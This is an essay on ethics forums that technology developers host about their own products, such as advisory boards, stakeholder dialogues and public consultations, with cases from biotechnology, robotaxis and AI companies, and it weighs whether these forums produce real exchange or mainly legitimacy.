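# When Developers Host the Ethics Conversation About Their Own Products: Advisory Boards, Stakeholder Dialogues and Consultations in Biotech, Self-Driving Cars and AI

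## What a company-hosted ethics conversation is

Companies that develop a contested technology often organise the discussion of whether and how people should use it. A drug company might appoint a panel of ethicists, a seed company might invite environmental campaigners to a series of meetings, and an AI company might pay a university to poll several thousand people about how its chatbot should behave. Each of these is a "hosted forum", a term used here for any conversation about a company's own product that the company convenes, pays for or sets the terms of.

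Governments hold such discussions too, through hearings, parliamentary committees and national ethics commissions. But a government answers to voters for what it does afterwards, while a company answers mainly to its owners and usually has a financial stake in the outcome. So people disagree about the value of company-hosted forums. Supporters think that a company that listens to outsiders early will learn of serious objections while it can still change the product. Critics suspect that the company has already decided and is holding the discussion to win acceptance.

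### The three forms

An advisory board is a standing group of outside experts who give a company non-binding advice. Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, set one up in 1998, when it was funding university research to isolate human embryonic stem cells, the cells from which all human tissues develop. According to *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice* (Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa, 2004), executives expected a public debate about the research, and senior managers suggested a board that could evaluate the methods and goals of the work from outside.

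In a stakeholder dialogue, a company meets organised groups such as campaigners, consumer bodies or unions. For example, a food manufacturer planning to use a genetically modified ingredient might meet an environmental group and a consumer federation every few months, with a paid mediator chairing. The groups' representatives speak for a membership and have to explain themselves to it afterwards, whereas people on an advisory board normally speak only for themselves.

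A public consultation collects the views of ordinary people through surveys, workshops or deliberation. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample twice, before and after its members read briefings, question experts and talk in small groups. The poll aims to find the opinions people would reach with more time and information, whereas an ordinary poll records the opinions they already have. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has paid for several deliberative polls, including one on AI chatbots.

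### What the host controls

The host of any of these forums makes most of the important choices before anyone else speaks, and a few more after everyone has finished:

- The question: whether to launch a product at all, or only how to launch it.
- The members: who receives an invitation, who chairs, and who can remove a member.
- The information: which test results, plans and internal objections the participants see.
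- The timing: before the company has committed money to a design, or a month before the launch.
- The money: fees, travel, staff, and any budget for advice from experts whom the host did not pick.
- Publication: whether outsiders ever read the advice, and in whose words.
- The reply: whether the company has to state what it did with the advice and why.

Control of the question, or framing, is probably the hardest form of control to notice from outside. *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves* (Paul Elias, Associated Press, July 2001) describes the boards of religion professors and bioethicists at the three American companies then working on human embryonic stem cells. The boards were there to help the companies settle practical questions, such as how to find egg or sperm donors and what to do with the embryos that the research destroyed. Both questions arise only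 if the research goes ahead, so a person who thinks that nobody should destroy an embryo for research has no answer to offer to either. Framing can be broader than this. According to Eaton and colleagues, Geron's managers wanted the goals of the research evaluated along with the methods, but in both cases the company decided how broad the question would be.

### Why the advice rarely binds

Under section 141 of the *General Corporation Law* of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board of directors manages a company's business or directs those who do. Only directors can sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, so a panel of outside ethicists cannot exercise them. The section also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts the company chose with reasonable care. This gives directors a legal reason to seek advice, but the section doesn't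 require them to follow it. Directors owe their duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the state's own guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains, and most of the people a company consults about ethics are not stockholders.

British law has much the same effect through a different rule. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, directors must exercise their powers independently, without subordinating them to the will of others. The law firm RPC, in *Oscars 2026*, reads the duty as letting directors rely on advisers so long as they judge for themselves whether to follow the advice. OpenAI stated the usual position when it introduced a council on well-being in 2025: ["We remain responsible for the decisions we make"](OpenAI).

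 That sentence comes from the company's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

Neither legal system forbids binding advice, however. Delaware lets a company's charter give directors' powers to other people, and in Britain a company's constitution, or an agreement the company has properly entered into, may limit its directors' future discretion. Meta agreed by contract to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, and Anthropic created a trust whose special shares let it elect some of the company's directors. The law only sets a default, which few companies have chosen to change, so a host that blames the law for its advisory board's weakness is overstating the case.

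### Legitimacy

If the advisers cannot decide anything, the company must want them for some other reason, perhaps better advice or legitimacy. The sociologist Mark Suchman, in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), defined legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" when judged by "some socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions". On this definition legitimacy is something an audience believes, so a company can have more or less of it than it deserves.

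Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a passenger approves of robotaxis because the rides are cheap. Moral legitimacy rests on the judgement that the company is acting rightly. Something has cognitive legitimacy when nobody thinks to question it, just as hardly anyone now questions a lift without an operator.

Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, a chapter Suchman co-wrote, drop the word "desirable" from the definition of legitimacy because it blurs legitimacy with status and reputation. They also describe four states an organisation can be in. It is "accepted" if people take it for granted, "proper" if they have examined it and approved, "debated" if they actively disagree about it, and "illegitimate" if they reject it. A company with a contested product starts out "debated".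 Hosting a forum offers it a way to become "proper", because it can then say that respected outsiders have looked at its work. The stem cell companies in Elias's story did this when they pointed to their advisers as proof of good conduct.

There is nothing wrong with a company hosting an ethics conversation if outsiders have a real chance to object and the company takes their objections seriously. The worry is ethics washing, where a company makes a show of ethical concern to escape criticism or regulation and carries on as before. Early in the history of corporate bioethics, MIT Technology Review warned that some companies could use advisers with little power as window dressing. Public trust can rise after a forum in either case, so distinguishing the two requires looking at what the company did differently.

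### Arnstein's ladder

Power is easier to observe than sincerity, and the best-known scale for measuring power comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) drew on her work with Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She equated participation with power and ranked eight arrangements by how much power citizens held.

| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What participants can do |
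|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Run the programme or institution |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Outvote the officials, or veto their plan |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate, under rules neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials judge the advice |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions, with no assurance of any effect |
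| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Hear about the plan, with no channel for a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Undergo "treatment" for their own attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Lend their names to someone else's plan |

Public consultations belong on rung four of Arnstein's ladder, where she put attitude surveys and public hearings. She complained that poor mothers kept telling survey interviewers they most wanted small playgrounds, when most of them did not know what else was on offer. They might have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was possible. A deliberative poll partly fixes this, because participants learn about the options before they answer. But it gives them no more power over the result, and if the host writes the list of options, participants may still not learn about alternatives the host left out.

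An advisory board normally sits on rung five of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, but it drops to rung one if its real function is to supply respectable names. The test is who advises whom. At meetings of the rubber-stamp committees Arnstein described, officials "educated, persuaded, and advised the citizens, not the reverse". Arnstein ranks boards above surveys, which can mislead when the host is a company, because a bioethics professor on the company's board often doesn't have to live with its plans, as Arnstein's citizens did with the plans they discussed. The people who do have to live with them may have gained nothing from the professor's appointment.

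Stakeholder dialogues are the hardest to classify. A dialogue is informing if the company only presents its plans, consultation if the groups can answer back, and partnership if they can bargain. Arnstein's Philadelphia case suggests what partnership takes. City officials brought an application of more than 400 pages to a hastily called meeting and asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest, got a couple of weeks to read it, and rewrote the section on participation. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for an organisation with its own staff, and the right to hold plans back from the city council until the two sides had settled their differences. About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities reached any significant sharing of power, and in all but one of those, angry citizens had pushed for it. If companies behave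 at all like cities, few hosts are likely to offer partnership unprompted.

Arnstein knew the ladder was crude. She wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. Another limit is that a forum's rung, though good evidence of whether participants could have forced a change, is weaker evidence of whether a change happened. In one of her examples, planners in Denver assumed that residents overcharged by local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their cheques, and the planners switched to creating credit institutions, even though they had only consulted the residents.

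### Value conflicts and factual disputes

The kind of disagreement participants bring also affects what they can achieve. Evidence could in principle settle a factual dispute, but a value conflict, which is a disagreement about what matters or who should decide, can persist even when everyone agrees on the facts. *Autism Scientists' Reflections on the Opportunities and Challenges of Public Engagement* summarises an example of this difference from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. People in the path of a tornado share a goal, so better information helps them act together. More science is unlikely to bring agreement on abortion, because the people who disagree about it have no such shared goal.

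In September 2026, for example, the Minneapolis City Council held a hearing on a proposal to require a paid, licensed driver in the front seat of every driverless taxi. Because the host was a public body, speakers could raise whatever they liked. Some cited data that the cars are safer than human drivers and others doubted it, as MPR News reported in *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026). Suppose everyone in the room had instead accepted that driverless taxis injure half as many people per mile as human drivers do.

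Much of the disagreement would remain. Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told the council he was worried about companies replacing drivers like him, and a lower injury rate would not protect his income. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident whose drivers sometimes cancel on him without warning, might choose a driverless car for reasons that have little to do with crashes. A third resident might want the kerb for buses and bicycles, however safely the taxis use it. Some of the conflict is over who should decide. San Diego's council voted unanimously that same month to ask the state of California to let cities determine whether and how driverless cars operate, according to *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (Voice of San Diego, 2026). In New York, the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions were keeping out Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, according to *New York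 City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). Waymo was by then running in ten other American cities, so the lack of a track record is unlikely to have been the only objection.

Daniel Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, argues that more research can deepen the division in disputes like these, because the world is complex enough that each side can find sound facts to support its position. He compares them to the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where an unofficial newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot, even though counting votes looks like a purely technical task. Courts ended the election dispute in 36 days. Sarewitz concludes that people have to debate their values through politics before science can help much.

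The two kinds of disagreement overlap, and Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) accept in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg* that nobody can cleanly separate facts from values. Even the agreed injury rate depends on a choice about what to count. Robin Wonsley, a council member who co-wrote the Minneapolis proposal, was also concerned about Waymo cars that had blocked traffic, got in the way of first responders and passed stopped school buses. Most of these incidents would never appear in a figure for injuries per mile. Still, the rough distinction is useful for judging a hosted forum. A company knows more about its product than anyone else and can answer a factual challenge with data, but to answer a value conflict it may have to change its plans or give up some control over the decision. It is therefore always tempted to ask "how safe is safe enough?" when some participants want to discuss whether the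 cars should come at all.

### From bioethics boards to AI councils

Corporate bioethics boards began in the 1990s. Jennifer Brian's *Assessing Corporate Bioethics* (2012) identifies the one at the drug company SmithKline Beecham as the first in the private sector. Geron, which worked on human embryonic stem cells, had a board in 1998, and the other two American companies in that field had boards by the middle of 2001. Around the same time, food and seed companies opened dialogues with critics of genetically modified crops. Developers of self-driving cars took up public outreach in the second half of the 2010s. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and dissolved it about a week later. Meta began paying for deliberative forums in 2022 and held one on generative AI in 2023. OpenAI introduced its well-being council in October 2025 and listed six members in June 2026.

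## The case that companies can host a real exchange

The case for company-hosted forums starts with timing. A company knows what it is building months or years before regulators, journalists or campaigners do, and until they find out, only the company can arrange an informed discussion of the product. By the time a government holds a hearing, the company may have spent most of the money and customers may already depend on the product. Supporters of hosted forums have to believe that a company will show outsiders its plans while it can still change them cheaply, and that it would rather hear an objection early than late, but they don't have to believe that companies are unusually virtuous.

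### Seeing the plans early

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an outside board in 2018. The Axon AI Ethics Board described its job as advising on AI-powered policing technologies "under consideration or development", without formally approving any product. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, staffed the board. Nine members later wrote, in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), that they had gained an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were making and considering making next. That view included plans for future products, whereas campaigners can examine only what is already on sale.

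This works only if the company shows its plans before its leaders have made up their minds, which can happen well before the engineering starts. Axon told the board in 2021 about a proposal to mount a Taser on drones and other robots, according to the Policing Project (2023). Although the product was still at an early stage, Fortune (2022) reported that Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had already argued in a 2019 book for putting such drones in schools.

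The company's head start covers only some of the facts. Engineers know what a camera can record, but people who live under heavy policing know more about what officers do with the recordings. The signatories of a letter to Axon's board, published by the digital rights group EFF (2018), insisted on including survivors of mass incarceration and of police violence. Advisers who have promised to keep a plan secret cannot ask the people it would affect, so the company has to invite those people too.

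### Changing the design while it is cheap

Before launch, a company can often meet an objection by changing a product's design or code. In 2019 Axon's board published advice on automated licence plate readers, cameras that log the number plates of passing cars. Axon then developed Fleet 3, a video system for police cars and its first product with a plate reader. The company gave the board new information, the board revised its advice, and after a series of meetings Axon agreed to adopt nearly all of it, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. Both sides learned something, as supporters of hosted forums hope they will. OpenAI reports that it also consulted experts informally while developing parental controls for ChatGPT.

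However, some objections have no design solution. The letter to Axon's board warned that design decisions alone could not ensure ethical use. It suggested contracts that forbid certain uses and let Axon withdraw its products from customers who break the rules, and it raised the possibility of refusing some sales. Refusing a sale costs the company about the same whether an adviser suggests it three years or three weeks before launch. Cancelling a product early saves the remaining development budget, but the company still gives up the income it expected. Early advice therefore makes a product much cheaper to improve but only somewhat cheaper to abandon.

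### Wanting to know

A company also needs a reason to listen. One explanation of why Axon wanted a board, quoted by Police1, a news site for police officers, was that AI "could die an early death if the world freaks out" and states ban it. Jim Bueermann, who helped start the board and ran its first meeting, told the same audience that members served policing best by telling Axon the truth, even when it was uncomfortable.

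Fear of a backlash is a believable motive, but it doesn't always lead a company to change its product. Executives who think the public has a point will want to find out what it is and fix the product, but those who think the public has misunderstood will want help with explaining. The favourable view therefore holds only if executives consider it possible that they are wrong, critics have enough power (through laws, customers or the company's own staff) to harm the company if it ignores them, and the advice reaches somebody who can change the product.

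### Palazzo and Scherer: legitimacy through argument

So far the case rests on prudence. In *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, Palazzo and Scherer (2006) make the more ambitious argument that companies now have to justify themselves in public if they want society to accept them at all.

Palazzo and Scherer begin with an older division of labour. Governments held power over people and had to justify it, while companies counted as private and could pursue profit as long as they obeyed the law and ordinary custom, as the economist Milton Friedman recommended. That arrangement assumes that law and custom are clear about what companies should do. But a multinational company faces legal and moral demands that conflict between countries, with no world government to settle them, and even within one country people's values have drifted apart. Palazzo and Scherer conclude that companies can rely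 less and less on being taken for granted (Suchman's cognitive legitimacy), and that lobbying and branding, which appeal to self-interest (pragmatic legitimacy), provoke growing resistance. They cite American companies that moved offshore to lower their taxes. The practice had been accepted, but after the attacks of September 2001 it suddenly looked unpatriotic, and the companies had to defend it.

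That leaves moral legitimacy, which Palazzo and Scherer, following Suchman, say a company cannot engineer, manipulate or buy. Trying to may even make people more indignant. The company has to give good reasons for what it does and accept better ones when it hears them.

The model for this exchange comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. He distinguished communicative action, in which people seek an agreement that each can freely accept because of the arguments, from strategic action, in which they use threats and rewards to get their way. In the theory of democracy that Palazzo and Scherer take from him, a decision is legitimate if it comes out of public discussion among free and equal citizens, and voting alone is not enough. *Toward a Political Conception of Corporate Responsibility* (Scherer and Palazzo, 2007) extended the idea into a general theory of the company as a political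 actor. In a 2008 passage that Edward and Willmott quote, Scherer and Palazzo describe companies submitting their growing power to "democratic processes of control and legitimacy". Under their proposal, companies could still seek profit and markets would still run most daily business, but a company would have to answer when citizens challenged it.

This supports hosted forums if a company can't get the same benefit from a forum that is only for show, which is less certain than Palazzo and Scherer suggest. Under Suchman's definition, a company that deceives its audience can keep its legitimacy as long as the audience never finds out. Palazzo and Scherer rely on citizens to look deeply into a company's operations and force it to disclose them, but those citizens have little to examine when a board meets in private and publishes nothing.

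Most hosts also offer less than the theory requires. Palazzo and Scherer want companies to take part in a public debate that civil society largely runs, whereas a company that hosts a forum chooses the question as well as answering the critics. According to *Corporate Power and Democracy*, the idea that organisations can legitimise decisions by ["including stakeholder representatives in their decision-making processes"](S23) goes back to Habermas.

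 An advisory board without a vote falls short of the standard that *Corporate power and democracy* (2023) describes, however candid its meetings are.

Palazzo and Scherer admit two further difficulties. Companies often join these discussions only when forced to, as when activists put sweatshop conditions on the public agenda. And some opponents, including those who fight abortion or genetically modified food, would regard any compromise with a company as a betrayal of their deepest beliefs. In such cases, they write, discussion may leave the conflict unresolved or even fuel it. This concession is serious because contested technologies often provoke such conflicts.

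### Brand, Blok and Verweij: dialogue without consensus

Brand, Blok and Verweij (2019), in *Stakeholder Dialogue as Agonistic Deliberation*, argue that consensus is often the wrong aim when a company's core business conflicts with a campaign group's cause. "Agonistic" describes a contest between opponents who accept each other's right to compete. Markets work by letting companies favour their own interests within limits, so a company that claims to argue impartially is probably pretending. Campaign groups depend on members and donors who support them for being critical. A group that agrees too easily with a company risks losing its independence and its income.

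Brand and colleagues therefore drop the Habermasian norms that participants should aim at consensus and set self-interest aside. In one of their examples, a campaign group wants a company to stop marketing to children and the company wants to continue. They agree to end the marketing for a limited set of unhealthy products. This is a compromise and not a consensus, because the two sides needed to agree only on what to do and could still disagree about what matters. The group still thinks all of it should stop, but fewer advertisements reach children.

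The company should admit what a change would cost it, because hiding its self-interest leads to distrust and unstable agreements. That cost is relevant information for the discussion, but "it would cost us money" does not by itself justify refusing the change.

Participants must still follow three norms. They must give reasons and respond to the other side's, respect their opponents' right to a different view, and not try to dominate the other side. Brand and colleagues compare this to a criminal trial, where prosecution and defence fight hard but the institution would collapse if one of them controlled it. Even when the parties settle nothing, they may learn exactly where and why they disagree.

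On this account, a group can attend a company's meetings and campaign against it in the same week, as some groups do even though the companies want them to stop. It can also walk out, as several did from the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Campaign groups get most of their bargaining power from these freedoms, so the dialogue loses its value if the host requires participants to stay silent in public.

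The norm against domination is the hardest for a host to meet. Brand and colleagues recommend their approach especially where power is unequal, because it lets the weaker side disagree openly instead of joining a false consensus. But disagreeing openly doesn't give that side the means to act, and the host still owns the product and makes the decision. Selection is also a problem, because radical groups tend to stay away unless a company will meet their demands in full, while moderate groups accept partial gains. A host could follow every norm and still never hear from the people who want no product at all.

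### Why advisers join

Individual experts face a similar choice. The nine Axon advisers wrote that they had joined believing they could steer the company towards less harmful technology, and that for a time they did. They credited the board with Axon's withdrawal of a tool that collected data from social media, its support for laws on licence plate readers, and a new coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. They also valued being able to tell legislators and the public what the industry was considering. They wrote this while resigning in protest, so they had little reason to flatter Axon, though they may have wanted to show that their years on the board had achieved something.

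Advisers also argue that refusing to take part leaves the decisions to insiders. The ethics board of the stem cell company Advanced Cell Technology published a defence of its own work, and the AI researcher Joanna Bryson defended Google's short-lived outside council, to which the company had appointed her. Bryson explains in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that the council was about to spend a full day testing Google's internal policy on face recognition, at least a quarter of the time the company expected from its members. To check whether Google's staff had realistic expectations, she had asked them who they thought she was and what she could have done. She concluded that they had wanted blunt critics who could also listen. She argued that companies must obey the law when it comes but cannot simply wait for it. With the council gone, Google presumably still had its policy,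 but nobody from outside had tested it.

Bryson's argument holds only if Google would have kept using the policy, its own staff would have missed problems that the council would have caught, and the company would have acted on what it heard. Nobody can check these conditions because the council never met. Bryson herself wrote "We'll never know" about whether it could have reached a consensus. An adviser's name may also help a company resist regulation, which should be weighed against the benefits of advising.

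Another problem with the argument for staying on as an adviser is that it applies however often the company ignores its advisers, since leaving would still hand the next decision to insiders. The nine advisers who resigned at Axon had accepted that their role was advisory and had seen the company reject their advice before. They resigned when it announced a plan for Taser drones in schools and public places without the consultation it had promised. An adviser who would never leave gives the company little reason to listen, so the case for joining is stronger for people who have decided in advance what would make them quit.

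### What the favourable view predicts

If companies can host a real exchange, there should be products whose designs changed after advice, with enough of a record to compare the plans before and after. Axon's Fleet 3 is a reasonable candidate for an example, although a full test would also require evidence that Axon wouldn't have made the same changes without the advice.

If these exchanges are real, some companies should also give up products on their advisers' advice. Axon's ethics board asked the company to commit not to develop face matching, including for body cameras, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. This is good evidence that advice can stop a product, but the board objected partly because face recognition was not yet reliable enough, and a company gives up less by dropping something that works badly. It would be stronger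 evidence if a company abandoned a product that worked well and would have sold, because its advisers objected to the surveillance.

Disagreement should also leave a record. Axon's advisers voted 8–4 against a limited trial of the Taser drone and began a public report on their deliberations. Former members published it in January 2023, after they had resigned. Healthy forums should publish such reports while their members are still serving, and include the minority's view and the company's reply. If Brand and colleagues are right, campaign groups should keep criticising their hosts in public and describe their agreements as partial. Palazzo and Scherer's theory implies that a company caught staging a discussion should lose more trust than it gained.

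The argument from timing is the easiest to test. If it is right, forums that meet before a company has committed itself should change the company's plans more than forums that meet just before launch, and at least some of the changes should cost the company money. If early forums change plans no more than late ones, the company's head start matters much less than the argument's supporters believe.

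## The case that these forums mainly produce legitimacy

A company could show outsiders its plans early, listen politely and then build what it was going to build anyway. It might still gain legitimacy, because far more people hear that a company has an ethics board than hear what the board advised. Critics of hosted forums think this is the usual outcome, but they explain it differently. Some accuse companies of deliberate ethics washing. Others describe co-optation, in which the company gradually absorbs the sincere people who join. A third explanation is framing, in which everyone may behave well but nobody gets to ask whether the company should build the product at all. The difference matters because replacing a dishonest executive might stop ethics washing but would not widen the questions a forum is allowed to ask.

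### Deliberate ethics washing

In the simplest version of this argument, a company expects a scandal, a lawsuit or a new law. It recruits people the public trusts and announces their names, but doesn't change its decisions. Journalists and legislators assume somebody is checking the company, and the pressure eases. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares the result to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

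Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, made an early case against drug and biotechnology companies hiring bioethicists as consultants. *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (Elliott, 2001) describes ethics consultants as people who "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics programme at the Wharton School, had compared them to outside accountants, arguing that companies pay accountants too, and that accountants stay honest because they need a reputation for integrity. Elliott replied that other people can check an accountant's work, but an outsider can't tell whether an ethicist was persuaded by an argument or influenced by a fee, because ethicists start from different religions, theories and politics and may change their minds.

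In First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*, Daniel Callahan, co-founder of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, points out that a company can shop around until it finds a congenial group. The company then doesn't need to change anyone's mind. Approval from such a board would tell the public very little, even if every member were honest.

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made a similar accusation about AI in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019). Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" because it suited either no regulation or mild rules that required technical adjustments, and because it drew attention away from laws that would restrict or ban a product. While San Francisco and three other American cities were banning face recognition, Microsoft lobbied for milder laws, most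 notably in Washington state, that would require tests for bias.

The evidence that anyone planned this is weaker. Ochigame attended a meeting where Joichi Ito, then head of the Media Lab, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". But both claimed to have started with nobler intentions, and Ito thought the effort was "just taking the trajectory that these things take".

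Forums that achieve nothing may also have a more mundane explanation. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed twelve people, nine of them at AI companies, about involving the public in AI development. They found that members of the public who took part got no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. The obstacles included high costs, scattered responsibility within companies and no reward for being open about the work. Company staff might prefer to blame budgets rather than their managers, but the researchers had chosen some of them for their interest in public participation, so the sample was not hostile to the idea.

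Even a company that wants only legitimacy may have to change something to get it. Axon set up its board partly because it feared a ban, but it still changed its licence plate reader. A selfish motive is therefore poor evidence that a forum had no effect.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics against the opposite mistake of reducing ethics to the boards and voluntary schemes that companies label "ethics". Bietti defends ethics as a form of inquiry that lets people question any practice and compare ways of governing it. This defence supports ethics more than it supports hosted forums, because an advisory board whose members cannot question the product is not doing much ethics in Bietti's sense, however sincere the host is.

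### Co-optation

Advisers can be co-opted without anyone being dishonest. Elliott cites Laurie Zoloth, then president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, who thought the real temptations of advising companies were honour and status. For an adviser who values access to senior executives, the easiest way to keep it is to raise objections the company can use. After a few years, objections it can't use may start to seem naive to the adviser.

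Money can have a similar effect on a whole field. In 2000 the drug company Eli Lilly ended its annual gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center after the centre's journal ran articles critical of how doctors prescribed antidepressants, including Lilly's Prozac. Elliott, who had helped put that issue of the journal together, reports that some colleagues were encouraged that the editors had published the articles anyway, while others thought the funders would eventually win if editors faced such choices often enough. Ronald Green, who chaired the ethics board at the stem cell company Advanced Cell Technology and defended its work, shared some of this worry. *And now, ethics for sale?* (Boyce, 2001) quotes him as saying that corporate funding could "reduce the critical edge of the field".

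*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pull in AI. Universities short of public money push researchers towards topics that attract funding, and former critics of the industry end up training its next generation of ethics staff. The paper also draws on the scholar Lily Hu, who argues that ethics institutes and technology companies need each other. The companies' repeated moral failures keep the institutes in business, and the institutes help the companies deflect political demands.

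Ochigame gives an example from the Partnership on AI, which five large technology companies founded in 2016 and universities and non-profits later joined. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues at the Media Lab, a member of the Partnership, opposed such tools altogether, but the draft focused on using them responsibly. After criticism, the staff added that many experts thought courts should never detain people on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame considered this an easy concession because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold the tools. Ito complained privately that "they water down stuff we try to say". His researchers urged him to leave, but the Media Lab stayed, and the Partnership could keep listing it as a member.

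*The post-politics of partnership* (Ralston, 2025) traces a comparable process almost draft by draft, using 27 interviews and 400 pages of correspondence from freedom of information requests. The British government hosted the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which brought food companies such as Unilever and PepsiCo together with health groups to agree voluntary standards by consensus. An early draft of a pledge on calories would have had companies improve the nutrition of processed foods, reduce product sizes and market them responsibly. The Food and Drink Federation, the manufacturers' trade body, objected. Officials then moved the bargaining into emails, calls and meetings with the industry alone, while the open meetings stayed constructive in tone. Over six months, officials rewrote the pledge around "lifestyle choice" and individual responsibility. One interviewee from a civil society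 group felt that officials had invited the group "to rubberstamp something". Several groups eventually left, though the partnership ran for years.

Ralston argues that a consensus format makes open conflict look like failure, so the organisers move the conflict out of sight, where the companies have better access than the campaigners. This convincingly explains where the conflict went, but it's less clear that the format decided the result. The government had chosen voluntary pledges over legislation, so the food companies could have refused to sign under any format. Open disagreement might have produced no pledge, although the health groups could then have campaigned against a public refusal. A company that hosts its own dialogue can hide conflict more easily still, because it can settle the matter internally after the outside participants leave.

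Hosts sometimes have a reason to leave their critics independent. *Reasons of Power* examines Rosario, Argentina, where residents helped set the public budget. The government had suffered a crisis of legitimacy, and the process could help only if people saw it as independent, so co-opting the participants would have defeated the purpose. A company with a damaged reputation might reason the same way, though it needs only the appearance of independence. A company that brings in critics may also find that they change it more than it intended. Selznick (2015), in *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, looked back on his classic study of co-optation at an American public agency and warned that the practice can compromise too many of an organisation's own goals.

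The charge of co-optation also risks becoming impossible to disprove, and a charge that fits every outcome can't explain any of them. If advisers stay, a critic can call them captured, and if they resign, the critic can say that the company was never listening. If the company rejects a recommendation, the critic can call the forum a sham, and if it accepts one, the critic can call that a small concession for good publicity. Researchers on social movements have had a related argument about co-optation. According to *The inner struggle* (Guevara Fino, 2025), some object that the concept judges activists by standards of authenticity remote from their actual experience of politics. In *Social Movements in an Age of Participation*, Polletta reviewed cases from four parts of the world, reached a mixed verdict on official schemes for citizen input, and warned against dismissing them as "mere spectacle".

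### Framing

The British pledge shifted from what companies sell to what people choose to eat. A host can narrow a question this way without meaning to deceive anyone. Ben Green (2021) argues that since hardly anyone is against being ethical, the central dispute in technology ethics is over what "ethics" covers and who gets to define it.

Cynthia Dwork's work on fairness in algorithms is an example of how this can happen innocently. Dwork told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that managers at Microsoft encouraged her to study it because the company was developing a new advertising system and wanted to avoid regulatory problems. Ochigame thought Dwork's intentions were honest. The research was worth doing, but making an advertising system fairer does little for people who object to the system's existence. If companies mostly fund questions like Dwork's,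 then even without anyone lying, experts will know much more about how to improve products than about when to refuse them.

Public consultations can have the same problem. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", which means describing arrangements as inclusive when they take more from people than they give. One example is unpaid work, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to check for robots, which also produces labelled data for AI. Consultation is more deliberate, but it usually consists of short projects with no continuing commitment to the people involved. Sloane and colleagues contrast both with long partnerships built on mutual benefit, which they think will be very hard to achieve inside a company.

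They also explain why a good consultation can lose its value. Software is profitable because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost. A company might consult one community carefully while designing a product and then sell it in fifty others without asking anybody there. It learned little about those places from the original consultation, but it can still mention that consultation in all of them. Designers also sometimes turn to participation because they expect public resistance, and they are then likely to ask how to overcome the resistance rather than whether it is justified.

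Better record-keeping may not solve this. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), which concerns the public sector, argues that more refined systems for measuring participation are also more efficient at filtering out whatever doesn't fit an institution's categories. Suppose a parent at a workshop on a school chatbot says that she doesn't want the school to have one. If the reporting form has boxes only for privacy, accuracy and ease of use, the facilitator will either omit her view or file it under privacy, where the company will read it as a request for stronger privacy settings.

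Every conversation leaves something out, which is a difficulty for the framing critique. A narrow question can be the useful one, especially if a legislature has already debated a product and allowed it. Harcourt warns against assuming that the role of ethics is always to oppose AI, and people who have considered a product may decide that they want it. Hosts can also allow the broader question, as Axon did with face matching. The critique is strongest when some affected people want to refuse the product and the host gives them no way to say so.

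### What the critical view predicts

The critical view can be tested only if it rules out some outcomes. If ethics washing is common, companies can be expected to announce forums when a scandal or a bill threatens them, lose interest once the threat has passed, and publicise the members' names more than their advice. Where internal messages come to light, they should show employees discussing the forum mainly as public relations. A company that set up a board when it faced no such threat, and promptly published the board's criticisms, would be hard to explain on this view.

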